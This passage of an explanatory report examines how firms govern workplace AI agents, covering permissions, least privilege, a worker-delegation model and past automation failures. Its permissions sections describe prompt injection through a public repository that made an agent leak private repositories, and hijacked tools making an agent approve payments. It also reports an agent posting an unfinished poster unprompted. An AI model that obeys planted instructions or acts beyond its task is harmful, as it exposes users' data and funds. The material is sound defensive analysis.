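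The access-management company Okta also surveyed 292 executives for its 2026 report. 90% were confident that their organisation could see which AI tools its staff used, and 95% were confident that it could detect AI acting outside its intended scope. But only 53% said their organisation had an established strategy for deploying AI, and 34% said it always applied the same security controls to agents and other automated systems as to human staff. The rest could include organisations that usually apply the same controls, so Okta goes too far in concluding that nearly two-thirds of organisations apply weaker controls to agents.

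Okta also argues that the executives' confidence is misplaced, because about half of the workers it surveyed had used unapproved tools. But both results could be accurate, since the survey did not match executives with workers at their own firms, and an employer can see unapproved use without stopping it. Several of the Australian operators chose to monitor unapproved use rather than block it, partly because blocking could push staff onto personal devices that the operator can't see.

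A better test would be whether firms can produce a full list of their agents and retire the ones they no longer need. Okta's report opens with three questions every organisation should be able to answer, which are where its agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. It doesn't include figures on how many organisations can answer them or can retire an agent. In *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats*, Ward (2026) cites a survey by the cloud software company Nutanix in which 87% of executives said shadow AI creates business risk. Executives' concern about unapproved AI doesn't show that they can control the AI they have approved.

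If the controls don't work, deployment by the employer could do more harm than private use. A private agent can misuse one clerk's access rights, while a badly configured company agent can misuse those of every clerk in the department. A firm can find some of these faults by testing its controls before relying on them. For OpenClaw, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions work.

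## The case that permissions and incentives matter more

People who hold the third view think that how an agent was introduced matters less than what it has permission to do and what its user gains by checking its work. For example, an agent that can pay any supplier any amount is a risk to the building-supplies firm whether the clerk or the finance director chose it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies say in joint guidance that "privileges assigned to agents directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". Amazon made a related argument about one of its outages, saying that any tool could have caused it.

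The guidance describes a hypothetical organisation that deploys an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The records look normal because a trusted account made every change.

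This organisation chose the agent, knew what it was for and logged its actions, so it had much of the oversight described in the case for employer deployment. It lost control because the agent could do far more than its task required. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little authority tricks a program with more authority into acting for them.

### A separate identity for each agent

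A computer system can restrict an agent more tightly than the person using it only if the system can tell the two apart. The separate accounts that Singapore's framework recommends make this possible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each agent's record also state which tools it has and when its authority ends.

An agent without a separate identity can get broad access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a programmer who connects an agent to a code-hosting service with one common type of access token. The agent gains about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them in every repository the programmer can open. The paper also cites a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

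*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies against giving each agent a service account, the kind of account they already use for software. Developers often set up service accounts with long-lasting credentials and permissions that nobody reviews. These accounts are riskier for agents than for ordinary software because an agent chooses its actions as it runs, using inputs its developer never saw, and can pass work to other agents. The paper recommends credentials that are valid for minutes and renew automatically, so a thief who copied one would have little time to use it.

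Giving an agent a separate identity could also make it harder to see who is responsible for it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the kind of registry that Singapore's framework recommends, as well as credentials that identify both the agent and its owner. With such credentials, if the clerk left the building-supplies firm, the firm would have to find the agent a new owner or retire it.

The technical standards for identifying and authorizing AI agents are unsettled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and how to link its actions to a person's approval. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent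 Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

### Narrow and temporary access

Once a system can recognise an agent, it can apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes matching access to the stakes. An agent could have standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to undo. For high-stakes tasks, it would receive access only when needed and only until the task ended, sometimes with a person's approval.

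At the building-supplies firm, the agent might be able to read invoices and orders at any time but have no general power to pay. After matching an invoice to an order, it requests permission to pay from the accounting system, which compares the supplier, amount and bank details with its own records. If they match, the system issues a permission that covers only that payment and expires after ten minutes. If a forged e-mail leads the agent to try to send the money elsewhere, the system blocks the payment.

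Tomašev and colleagues extend the principle to agents that delegate to other agents. An agent that delegates part of a task should grant only the access that part requires. If an agent starts to behave suspiciously, the system should revoke its permissions and those of every agent further down the chain.

The timing of permission checks matters too. In another hypothetical case from the joint guidance, the system checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at startup. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's components can then use account-management functions that should require a new check for every request. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends authorising each action separately, because one agent may hold credentials for customer records, e-mail, cloud servers and payments.

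Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software because an agent's needs are difficult to predict, a problem Booth and colleagues also raise. To explain one mismatched invoice, the clerk's agent might need a delivery note, an old contract or a colleague's e-mail. Without access to the one it needs, the agent gets stuck, and the clerk may ask for broader access to save time. But if the firm grants access to everything the agent might need, the access is no longer narrow. Agents can make this worse; *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that they often choose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would do.

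Narrow access also doesn't prevent mistakes within the agent's task. An agent with permission to pay a genuine supplier can still pay for goods that never arrived. Tomašev and colleagues do not test their design in a workplace, although many of the individual techniques are well established.

### Reversible actions and review

Agents will make some mistakes whatever the limits on their access, so it helps if people can undo them. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an e-mail, which is reversible, with sending one, making a financial trade or deleting a database. In their framework, an agent that fails at a reversible task can be replaced automatically by another, but one that fails at a critical, irreversible task has to stop or hand over to a person. Their framework, like Singapore's, also calls for a person to confirm irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

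Whether an action is reversible depends partly on how the firm sets up its systems. The building-supplies firm could hold every payment for a day and keep backups that the agent has no permission to delete. These measures require extra time and storage, but the joint guidance, as quoted by the company TinyFish, recommends that organisations prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

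Software teams have a similar safeguard for changes to production, the live systems that customers and staff rely on. A programmer or an agent makes the change on a separate copy, automated tests check it, and another person reviews it. A release system then applies the approved change using its own credentials. The agent never has access to production, so it can't skip the review even if someone tells it to.

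Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive constant approval requests may start to approve them without thinking. They suggest letting low-risk steps proceed without approval and asking more of the reviewer, such as a written justification, when the agent is uncertain or the situation is unusual. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, advises organisations to give agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

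### Controls on agents the firm doesn't know about

If permissions matter more than how an agent was introduced, the controls should work however it was introduced. Only some of them do when, for example, a clerk secretly runs an agent through their own login.

| Control | Effect on the clerk's secret agent |
|---|---|
| Separate identity | None, because the agent uses the clerk's identity |
| Narrow, expiring access | Limits the agent only as much as it limits the clerk |
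| One-day delay on payments | Applies to every payment the agent enters |
| Second person's approval for new bank details | Applies to every payment to new details |

The firm can build the delay and the second approval into its accounting system, where they apply to people and agents alike. These controls would give the firm some protection against the forged invoice without anyone first finding the agent. This is the best evidence for the third view, because the firm gets the same protection from either route.

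But only the clerk could narrow the secretly adopted agent's own access, for example by choosing a read-only token. Many workers won't know how to do this, and the firm couldn't confirm that they had. How an agent is introduced therefore affects which permissions are possible, even if the permissions do more to determine the damage.

### Agents that start work themselves

After an agent is adopted, a person normally decides which task to give it, but some agents now decide this themselves. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied one such agent, "Team Agent", at their own company. It worked in the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams over five months. People could ask it for help, but it could also act without being asked, for example by filing a bug report after reading a discussion.

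Team Agent had its own service account, and an administrator in each team chose which folders it could open by default. These access settings did not prevent some of the problems it caused. In one case, a team member saved an unfinished poster in a team folder and told a colleague in the chat that it was going well. The agent then posted a link to the poster. It was allowed to open the folder, but it didn't recognise that the poster wasn't ready to be seen.

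It is hard to say who initiated that action. The developers built an agent that acts unprompted, the team adopted it, the administrator gave it access to the folder, and two colleagues had a conversation that triggered it. None of them asked it to share the poster. The distinction between worker-initiated and employer-mandated use describes how the team came to use the agent, but does little to explain why the agent shared the poster.

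All team members signed a consent agreement before the agent joined, yet one of the people Qadri and colleagues interviewed felt that it had been "thrust upon us". Another did not remember the team agreeing to receive private messages from the agent, although it could send them only to people on a list that the team controlled.

These feelings affected how people used the agent. Interviewees who felt they had a say in adopting it tended to be patient with its mistakes and keep experimenting, while those who felt it had been imposed were less tolerant. This is evidence against the third view, since it suggests the route can change how much effort people put into working with an agent. The evidence comes from interviews with 17 people, 11 of them software engineers, at the company that built the agent. The interviewers had no part in developing the agent.

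The study also found that shared documents and chats were poorly suited to an agent that acts by itself. When Team Agent made a series of unwanted edits, people had no easy way to isolate and undo them. Qadri and colleagues recommend separate permissions for agents, visible labels on their actions and better ways to undo them. They also want organisations to specify who is responsible for what an agent does, and to let it act unprompted only after it has proved reliable on tasks people give it.

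### A model of delegation and checking

Many of these controls depend on someone being willing to check. An article in New Business says the people responsible for an agent should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". Huang and colleagues' mathematical model shows what can happen when they have little incentive. The model covers AI in general, and applies to an agent when a person can check the result before it does any harm.

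In the model, a worker has one task and makes two choices. The worker picks d, the probability of delegating the task to AI, and s, the effort spent checking the AI's work. Both range from 0 to 1. The probability that the task succeeds is:

p(d,s) = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

Each term is one way to succeed. The worker can do the task correctly by hand, delegate it to an AI that gets it right, or notice that the AI got it wrong and redo the task correctly.

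Delegating and checking also affect how much work the task takes:

cost(d,s) = d·[C_v(s) + C_a + C_w·φ(s)·(1 − p_a)] + (1 − d)·C_w

The part in square brackets is the cost of checking the AI's output, running the AI and redoing the task after finding an error. The table explains the symbols and gives Huang and colleagues' default values. The units are arbitrary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Default value |
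|---|---|---|
| p_w | Worker's chance of success by hand | 0.75 |
| p_a | AI's chance of success | 0.65 |
| α | Worker's checking skill | Varies from 0 to 1 |
| β | Worker's efficiency at doing the task by hand | Varies from 0 to 1 |
| φ(s) | Chance of noticing an AI error | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |
| C_w | Worker's cost of doing the task by hand | 5(1 − β) |
| C_a | Cost of running the AI | 0 |
| C_v(s) | Cost of checking | s |
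| b_W, ℓ_W | Worker's gain from success, loss from failure | 8, 6 |
| b_I, ℓ_I | Firm's gain from success, loss from failure | 14, 12 |
| ξ | Weight the firm gives to the worker's cost | 0.3 |

The worker's utility U_W and the firm's utility U_I, which measure how good the outcome is for each of them, are:

U_W = b_W·p − ℓ_W·(1 − p) − cost

U_I = b_I·p − ℓ_I·(1 − p) − ξ·cost

The worker chooses d and s to maximize U_W. The firm has more to lose from a failure and cares less about the worker's effort, so it often wants more checking than the worker chooses to do.

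#### Why behaviour jumps

For any given level of checking, each equal increase in d changes the worker's utility by the same amount. The worker therefore does best by either always delegating or never delegating, depending on whether delegating is worth it. A tiny change in circumstances can move d from 0 to 1.

A worker with a checking skill of 0.1 finds so few errors that checking isn't worth the effort. Delegating without checking gives this worker a utility of 3.1. Working by hand gives more if the worker's efficiency is above 0.72 and less if it is below. At that point the choice makes almost no difference to the worker, but the firm's utility drops from 7.08 to 4.9.

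Checking effort can also jump as checking skill improves. A worker with an efficiency of 0.9 does the task by hand until their checking skill reaches about 0.59, then delegates it with a checking effort of 0.87, and the firm's utility rises from 7.35 to 8.07. For slower workers who already delegate, checking effort starts near zero and rises gradually with checking skill.

Some of these results depend on the model's assumptions. Huang and colleagues show that if a little checking finds almost nothing, workers who delegate can also jump from no checking to a lot. If delegating becomes more awkward the more a worker does it, some workers delegate only part of the time, and the shift from manual work is more gradual.

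#### Four workers

Consider a worker who is fast but checks poorly, with an efficiency of 0.9 and a checking skill of 0.1. Doing the task by hand costs this worker 5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5. The utilities are:

- **Worker, by hand:** 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 4.0
- **Worker, delegating unchecked:** 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1
- **Firm, by hand:** 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.35
- **Firm, delegating unchecked:** 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9

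The worker prefers to do the task by hand, which is also better for the firm. The table compares this worker with three others, assuming that anyone who delegates checks as much as suits them best.

| Worker | Efficiency | Checking skill | Worker's utility: by hand / delegating | Worker's choice | Firm's utility: by hand / delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, poor checker | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.0 / 3.1 | By hand | 7.35 / 4.9 |
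| Fast, fair checker | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.0 / 3.86 | By hand | 7.35 / 7.79 |
| Slow, poor checker | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 / 3.1 | Delegate, unchecked | 6.75 / 4.9 |
| Slow, good checker | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 / 4.03 | Delegate, with checking | 6.75 / 8.48 |

Both slow workers choose to delegate, but the firm benefits only when the worker is a good checker. The good checker puts in an effort of about 0.68 and succeeds 80% of the time, more often than either the worker or the AI alone. The poor checker succeeds only 65% of the time, so the firm loses 1.85 by leaving the choice to this worker.

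Huang and colleagues do not analyse employer mandates. A simple way to add one is to fix d at 1 and let the worker decide how much to check. The mandate lowers the firm's utility from 7.35 to 4.9 for the fast, poor checker, but raises it to 7.79 for the fast, fair checker. It makes no difference for the slow workers, who would delegate anyway.

On this reading, the route matters when it changes what a worker does. Whether that change is good for the firm depends largely on how well the worker checks the agent's work, so neither route is better in general.

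#### Changing the incentives

If a firm can observe checking, it can pay workers to check. Huang and colleagues try a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort, and find that more workers check and fewer delegate in ways that harm the firm. With this reward, a worker with an efficiency of 0.5 starts to check at a skill level of about 0.14 instead of 0.18.

The slow, poor checker in the table, with a skill of 0.1, still wouldn't check. Even with maximum effort, this worker would notice only one AI error in six and succeed 69% of the time, compared with 75% when doing the task by hand. The firm would do better to train this worker, ask someone else to check, or keep the task manual. Incentives alone are therefore not enough, because a willing reviewer must also be able to find the errors.

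A more reliable AI can leave the firm worse off. Suppose the AI's chance of success rises from 0.65 to 0.70. A worker who checks poorly, with an efficiency of 0.8, would switch from manual work to unchecked delegation, and the firm's utility would fall from 7.2 to 6.2. If the AI became as reliable as the worker, at 0.75, unchecked delegation would give the firm 7.5, more than the worker's manual work does. The conflict in these examples arises because the AI takes little effort to use but is less reliable than the worker.

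The model does not include permissions, but one can represent them by reducing the firm's loss when the AI fails. If narrow access and a payment delay halved that loss, from 12 to 6, unchecked delegation would be worth 7.0 to the firm instead of 4.9. That is slightly less than the 7.35 the firm gets from the fast worker's manual work, and more than the 6.75 it gets from the slow worker's. The choice to halve the loss is arbitrary, but the example shows how better permissions could make up for poor checking.

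#### What the model leaves out

Huang and colleagues chose the default values to make these patterns visible rather than to describe a real workplace, so the numbers in the examples illustrate possible outcomes and can't be used to estimate how common they are. They also fit the model to 38 chest X-ray cases from one clinician, as a demonstration rather than a test.

The model also leaves out several things that could make the route more important:

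- **Concealment:** Workers in the model have no reason to hide their use of AI. A clerk who keeps an agent secret can't easily ask a colleague to check its work, and the firm can't reward checking it doesn't know about.
- **Learning:** A worker's efficiency and checking skill stay the same. In reality, practice might improve them, or delegation might weaken them, as the junior developers whom Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed feared. A mandate that helped the firm at first could then become harmful.
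- **Gaming:** Fixing d at 1 assumes that staff delegate the real task. Under a usage target, a clerk could give the agent pointless tasks to reach the required number and go on matching invoices by hand.
- **Harm to other people's work:** The model has one worker and one task. If the clerk's agent overwrites the bank details in the supplier list, other clerks may send payments to the wrong account. They could check their own work carefully and still rely on a list that somebody else's agent had changed.

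## What earlier automation showed

Workers' skills change over years of working with a machine, although a mathematical model can hold them fixed. Researchers studied these changes in cockpits, factories and hospitals long before AI agents existed. Employers imposed most of this older technology, but workers chose or built some of it, so it offers a partial test of the three views.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

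In a 1997 paper on how people work with automated systems, Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that researchers still use.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Use | Operators voluntarily switch automation on or off |
| Misuse | Operators rely on it too much, so they monitor it poorly or make biased decisions |
| Disuse | Operators neglect it or use it too little |
| Abuse | Designers automate a task, and managers introduce the result, without due regard for how it affects people's performance |

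*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the problem they want to detect is. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is forged, and a detector catches every forgery but also flags 2% of genuine invoices. For each forgery it finds, it flags about 20 genuine invoices, so roughly 95% of its alarms are false. A clerk who understandably learns to ignore the alarms will also miss the forgery.

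The first three terms describe what operators do when they have a choice. According to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), they may choose badly because they don't realise they could do the task another way, or because they misjudge how well they or the machine would do it. This weakens the case for worker choice, which assumes that workers judge such things fairly well.

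Abuse comes from the people who design and introduce the automation, and Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Requiring operators to use the automation doesn't fix this. If the clerk's employer made staff acknowledge every alarm, 95% would still be false, and staff would probably learn to click through them.

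### Monitoring work that people no longer do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the work that automation leaves to people can be harder than the original job. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to operators, who usually have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants that run continuous processes, with some examples from aircraft.

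Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. After months of watching the machine, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, overcorrecting and sending the process swinging around its target instead of adjusting it with a few smooth actions. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual.

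An operator who has to take over suddenly also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process and has no time to build one. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

Studies of attention found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can alert them when something does, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company requires a clerk to approve each of an agent's payments, the clerk could likewise approve them without noticing what they are.

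When a company automates a decision because a computer makes it better than a person could, the operator has no good way to check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

These problems can stay hidden for years. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Bainbridge also suggested that machines should fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

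These effects do not depend on who chose the machine. A clerk who privately delegates all invoice matching would lose practice as surely as one whose employer required it, which favours the third view. But a clerk who has a choice can keep matching some invoices by hand, as the junior developers in Brazil kept business rules for themselves. Once a firm has rebuilt the process around an agent, the clerk can do this only if the firm allows time for it.

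Bainbridge based the argument on earlier studies and experience of industrial plants, and did not compare compulsory with voluntary automation. In one anecdote that does concern compulsion, night-shift operators at an automated plant switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

### When people cannot refuse

Research on office technology has looked at compulsory use more directly. Much of it starts from the technology acceptance model, in which people intend to use a system if they find it useful and easy to use. Researchers had tested the model mostly where people could choose not to use the system.

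In *Do I really have to?* (2002), Brown, Massey and colleagues tested models of technology acceptance in a bank where use was compulsory, and found that the factors were related differently from when use was voluntary. Venkatesh and Davis (2000) had already found one such difference in a study of four organisations, two of which required staff to use a new system. The opinions of people who mattered to staff directly affected their intention to use the system only where it was compulsory, and this effect faded within about three months as staff gained experience.

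Management can still influence how people feel about a system they have to use. In *Managing Change in Mandatory Adoption Situations*, Massey, Montoya-Weiss and Brown (1997) describe a company that had bought nearly 30 banks and was moving them all to the same computer system. The researchers expected trust and job redesign to shape employees' attitudes. *Organisational influences on attitudes in mandatory system use environments*, a later study of a compulsory system at a company that owned several banks, found that the attitudes of people around the user, top management's commitment and perceived benefits to the organisation were all important influences on users' attitudes.

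*User adoption of mandatory enterprise technology* reports that stockbrokers viewed a compulsory system more negatively the longer they used it.

Requiring people to use a tool also makes usage figures less informative. If a tool is optional, a fall in use may be a sign that it has stopped working well, but use of a required tool stays at 100% whatever people think of it. *Understanding technology acceptance in a mandatory environment*, a literature review, cautions that usage may not show how people feel about a system. An employer that requires an agent therefore loses one of the signals that the case for worker choice relies on, and has to find out about faults in some other way, such as by asking staff or auditing results.

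These studies measured attitudes and intentions, mostly in banks and similar firms. They don't show whether people who had to use a system checked its output less carefully.

### Two children's hospitals

Hospitals offer harder evidence because they count deaths. Computerised order entry, in which doctors enter prescriptions and tests into a computer instead of writing them on paper, generally reduces mistakes. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled 16 studies, excluding children, and found that hospitals made about half as many medication errors with these systems as with paper.

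The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced computerised order entry for physicians across the whole hospital in six days. *Unexpected Increased Mortality* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) compared death rates among children transferred from other hospitals for specialised care in the 13 months before the change and the five months after it. Han, Carcillo and colleagues had expected the system to save lives, but the death rate rose from 2.80% to 6.57%. Of the 548 children in the second period, 36 died, compared with the roughly 15 who would have died at the earlier rate.

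After adjusting for other factors linked to mortality, Han and colleagues found that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). Chance is unlikely to explain an increase this large, but something else that changed at the same time could.

Seattle Children's Hospital introduced the same system in its intensive care unit. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) found no increase in deaths.

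| | Pittsburgh | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 2,533 intensive care patients, 284 of them transferred |
| Period before and after | 13 months and 5 months | 13 months and 13 months |
| Death rate, all patients studied | 2.80% before, 6.57% after | 4.22% before, 3.46% after |
| Death rate, transferred patients | Same as above | 9.6% before, 6.29% after |
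| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

The Seattle researchers also compared the number of deaths with the number expected given how ill the children were. The ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.77, but this change was not significant either. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the system helped, and somewhat better evidence that it did not cause the kind of harm seen in Pittsburgh.

#### Why the results might differ

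Joseph Carcillo, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, blamed delays in treatment. In *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), he said an order for a child arriving in intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks, when writing it by hand had taken seconds. While a pharmacist was processing an order, the doctor could not add another. Nurses had been able to take drugs from a dispensing machine and prepare them at once, but now had to wait for the order to go through the computer.

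MDedge reports that the hospital also lacked working order sets (prepared groups of orders for common situations) and that a nurse had to activate each order after the doctor entered it. Clinicians had received their training three months before the launch, according to *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007), a short review of the study.

Other changes at the hospital make it hard to isolate the software's effect. In a letter to the journal, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) point out that the hospital had moved the dispensing of drugs to a central pharmacy and stopped staff from sending orders before a child had arrived and registered. Doctors and nurses also worked further apart while doctors were entering orders. Any of these changes could delay treatment. Results from the five months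 after the launch may also reflect the disruption of learning a new system more than its lasting effect.

The Seattle hospital had the advantage of going second. Its leaders worked with Pittsburgh's to identify what had gone wrong there, and Del Beccaro and colleagues say these lessons were essential. The Seattle hospital used standard order sets to save time, kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face.

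The studies covered different patients over different periods, so they do not amount to a controlled experiment. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), a set of comments by seven experts, calls them "almost non-comparable". The experts conclude that the results of such projects often depend more on the organisation than on the technology.

A third children's hospital found the opposite of Pittsburgh's result. *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, 2010) reports that deaths were 20% lower in the 18 months after order entry began. The hospital had also changed intensive care staffing and set up rapid response teams, so it couldn't attribute the decrease to the software alone.

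Management introduced order entry at all three hospitals, and the results ranged from a large rise in deaths to a fall. An employer's decision to impose a system is therefore a poor guide, by itself, to whether the system will be safe. This supports the third view, but permissions and incentives don't cover every difference between Pittsburgh and Seattle. The speed of the launch, the training and the emergency route around the system may also have mattered. No hospital left the choice to individual doctors, so the comparison can't show whether that would have been better or worse.

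### The Post Office and Horizon

In Pittsburgh, the hospital's own researchers investigated the deaths and published their findings. The UK's Post Office did the opposite with Horizon, the accounting system it began installing in branches in September 1999. Every branch has used a version of it since about early 2002. Most of the people affected were postmasters, who run branches under contract rather than as employees, though some Post Office employees also used Horizon.

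Horizon sometimes reported losses that did not exist. Some staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, knew before the launch that it could do this, according to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had the system. The inquiry found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known of the errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

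If Horizon showed, say, £5,000 more than a branch actually had, the Post Office would treat the difference as missing money and hold the postmaster liable for it under the contract. Some postmasters paid and kept their branches. The Post Office suspended thousands of others over apparent shortfalls and ended many of their contracts.

The Post Office also prosecuted people in England and Wales from 2000 to 2013, using Horizon's data as proof of theft, false accounting or fraud. Other authorities brought cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The inquiry estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. The families of 13 people told the Post Office they believe their relatives took their own lives because of Horizon's false shortfalls. The inquiry could not establish the cause in every case but considers the link a real possibility.

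The legal process made the errors harder to expose. Prosecutors often charged people with both theft and false accounting. Williams has little doubt that many defence lawyers advised their clients to admit false accounting because it carried a lower risk of immediate prison. A guilty plea meant no court tested the data. When a suspended postmaster accepted liability to be reinstated, the payment could also make the loss look real.

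Postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009, and a group of about 555 postmasters and others eventually sued together. In 2019 a judge accepted their main arguments. By mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. The inquiry has not yet published the volumes setting out its evidence on who knew what, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry website. Horizon is still in use, and in June 2026 the Post Office put off signing the contract for its replacement for the third time, as Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reports.

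The case counts against the argument that employers should deploy agents because they can keep central records. The Post Office had central records for every branch, but those records were wrong. Postmasters were best placed to notice the errors because they knew their own tills, but they could not force an investigation or switch to another system. They took the blame for a system they barely controlled, which is what Elish would call a moral crumple zone.

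The Post Office also had little incentive to look for errors in its favour. Its contracts let it recover an apparent loss whether or not the money had existed, so such errors cost it little until the lawsuits. A firm that made clerks pay for an agent's mistakes would have a similarly weak reason to look for them. Central records are therefore safer when workers can see the data about themselves and someone independent of the employer can examine disputes.

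### JPMorgan's spreadsheets

Tools that staff build for themselves can also fail on a large scale. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of Bainbridge's argument, describes a newer version of this problem in cloud computing, where cheap computing power can make systems less dependable if developers bypass company procedures. A much more expensive failure involved spreadsheets.

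In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. A trading team in the London office of the bank's Chief Investment Office had built up the positions. A management task force investigated the losses, and the bank published the task force's report in January 2013.

Part of the problem was how the office measured risk. Like other banks, JPMorgan used value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a day under fairly normal conditions. A specialist in the office built a new model to calculate it. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data by hand from one to the next.

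The task force found an error in one formula. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates:

intended result = (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

It divided by their sum instead:

actual result = (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

The formula's result was always half what it should have been. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the formula gave about 4.8% instead of about 9.5%. The task force concluded that the error probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the value-at-risk.

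People made the losing trades, but the spreadsheets helped make the positions look safer than they were. The office had been exceeding its risk limit in January 2012, when JPMorgan approved the new model, which cut the reported risk by about half. The office therefore had an incentive to accept the new figure without questioning it. The bank returned to its old model in May.

This is only partly a case of worker-initiated technology. The office built the model for its own use, but the bank's model reviewers approved it. The reviewers knew that people ran it by hand and expected the office to automate it, but the office never did. The specialist had not built a value-at-risk model before and had asked for more support than the bank gave.

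The case for worker choice rests on workers' knowledge of the task. The office's staff knew its trades better than the reviewers did, but that knowledge didn't expose the faulty formula. The case for employer control is no stronger here, since the bank had a review process but didn't follow up on its own request. The third view explains more of what happened, because the people who ran the model benefited from a low number and nobody else checked the spreadsheets closely enough.

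### How agents differ from these systems

Horizon kept accounts and JPMorgan's spreadsheets calculated a number, but people still had to decide whether to prosecute postmasters and whether to keep trading positions. An agent may act without any such decision.

Agents are also less predictable. The faulty spreadsheet formula gave the same wrong answer every time, so anyone who tested it with simple numbers could have found the mistake. An agent may handle the same invoice correctly one day and wrongly the next. Horizon's errors appeared only occasionally, and the Post Office denied them for years. A clerk who can't make an agent repeat its mistake could have as much trouble being believed.

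Some of Bainbridge's argument needs adjusting for agents. The limit of about half an hour applies to watching a display for rare events, whereas a clerk might read a list of finished payments at the end of the day. The loss of practice and the difficulty of following a machine that works faster than its supervisor carry over more directly. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to office work in which agents do the job and a person is supposed to step in if something goes wrong.

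The operators Bainbridge described often couldn't trace how a computer had reached a decision, whereas a clerk can ask an AI agent why it paid an invoice and get an answer in plain language. But the answer may be wrong, and a fluent explanation could make a bad payment look reasonable.

The historical cases can't show whether automation fails more often when employers impose it or when workers adopt it themselves. Lawsuits and public inquiries expose the failures of large compulsory systems, while an error in a private spreadsheet may never become known outside the department unless it causes a very large loss. Individual workers could also automate less on their own in the past. A doctor couldn't install an order entry system for a hospital, and a postmaster couldn't replace Horizon. With an agent and a login to the accounting system, a clerk can now automate a firm's payments without asking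 anyone.

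## Incidents with AI agents compared

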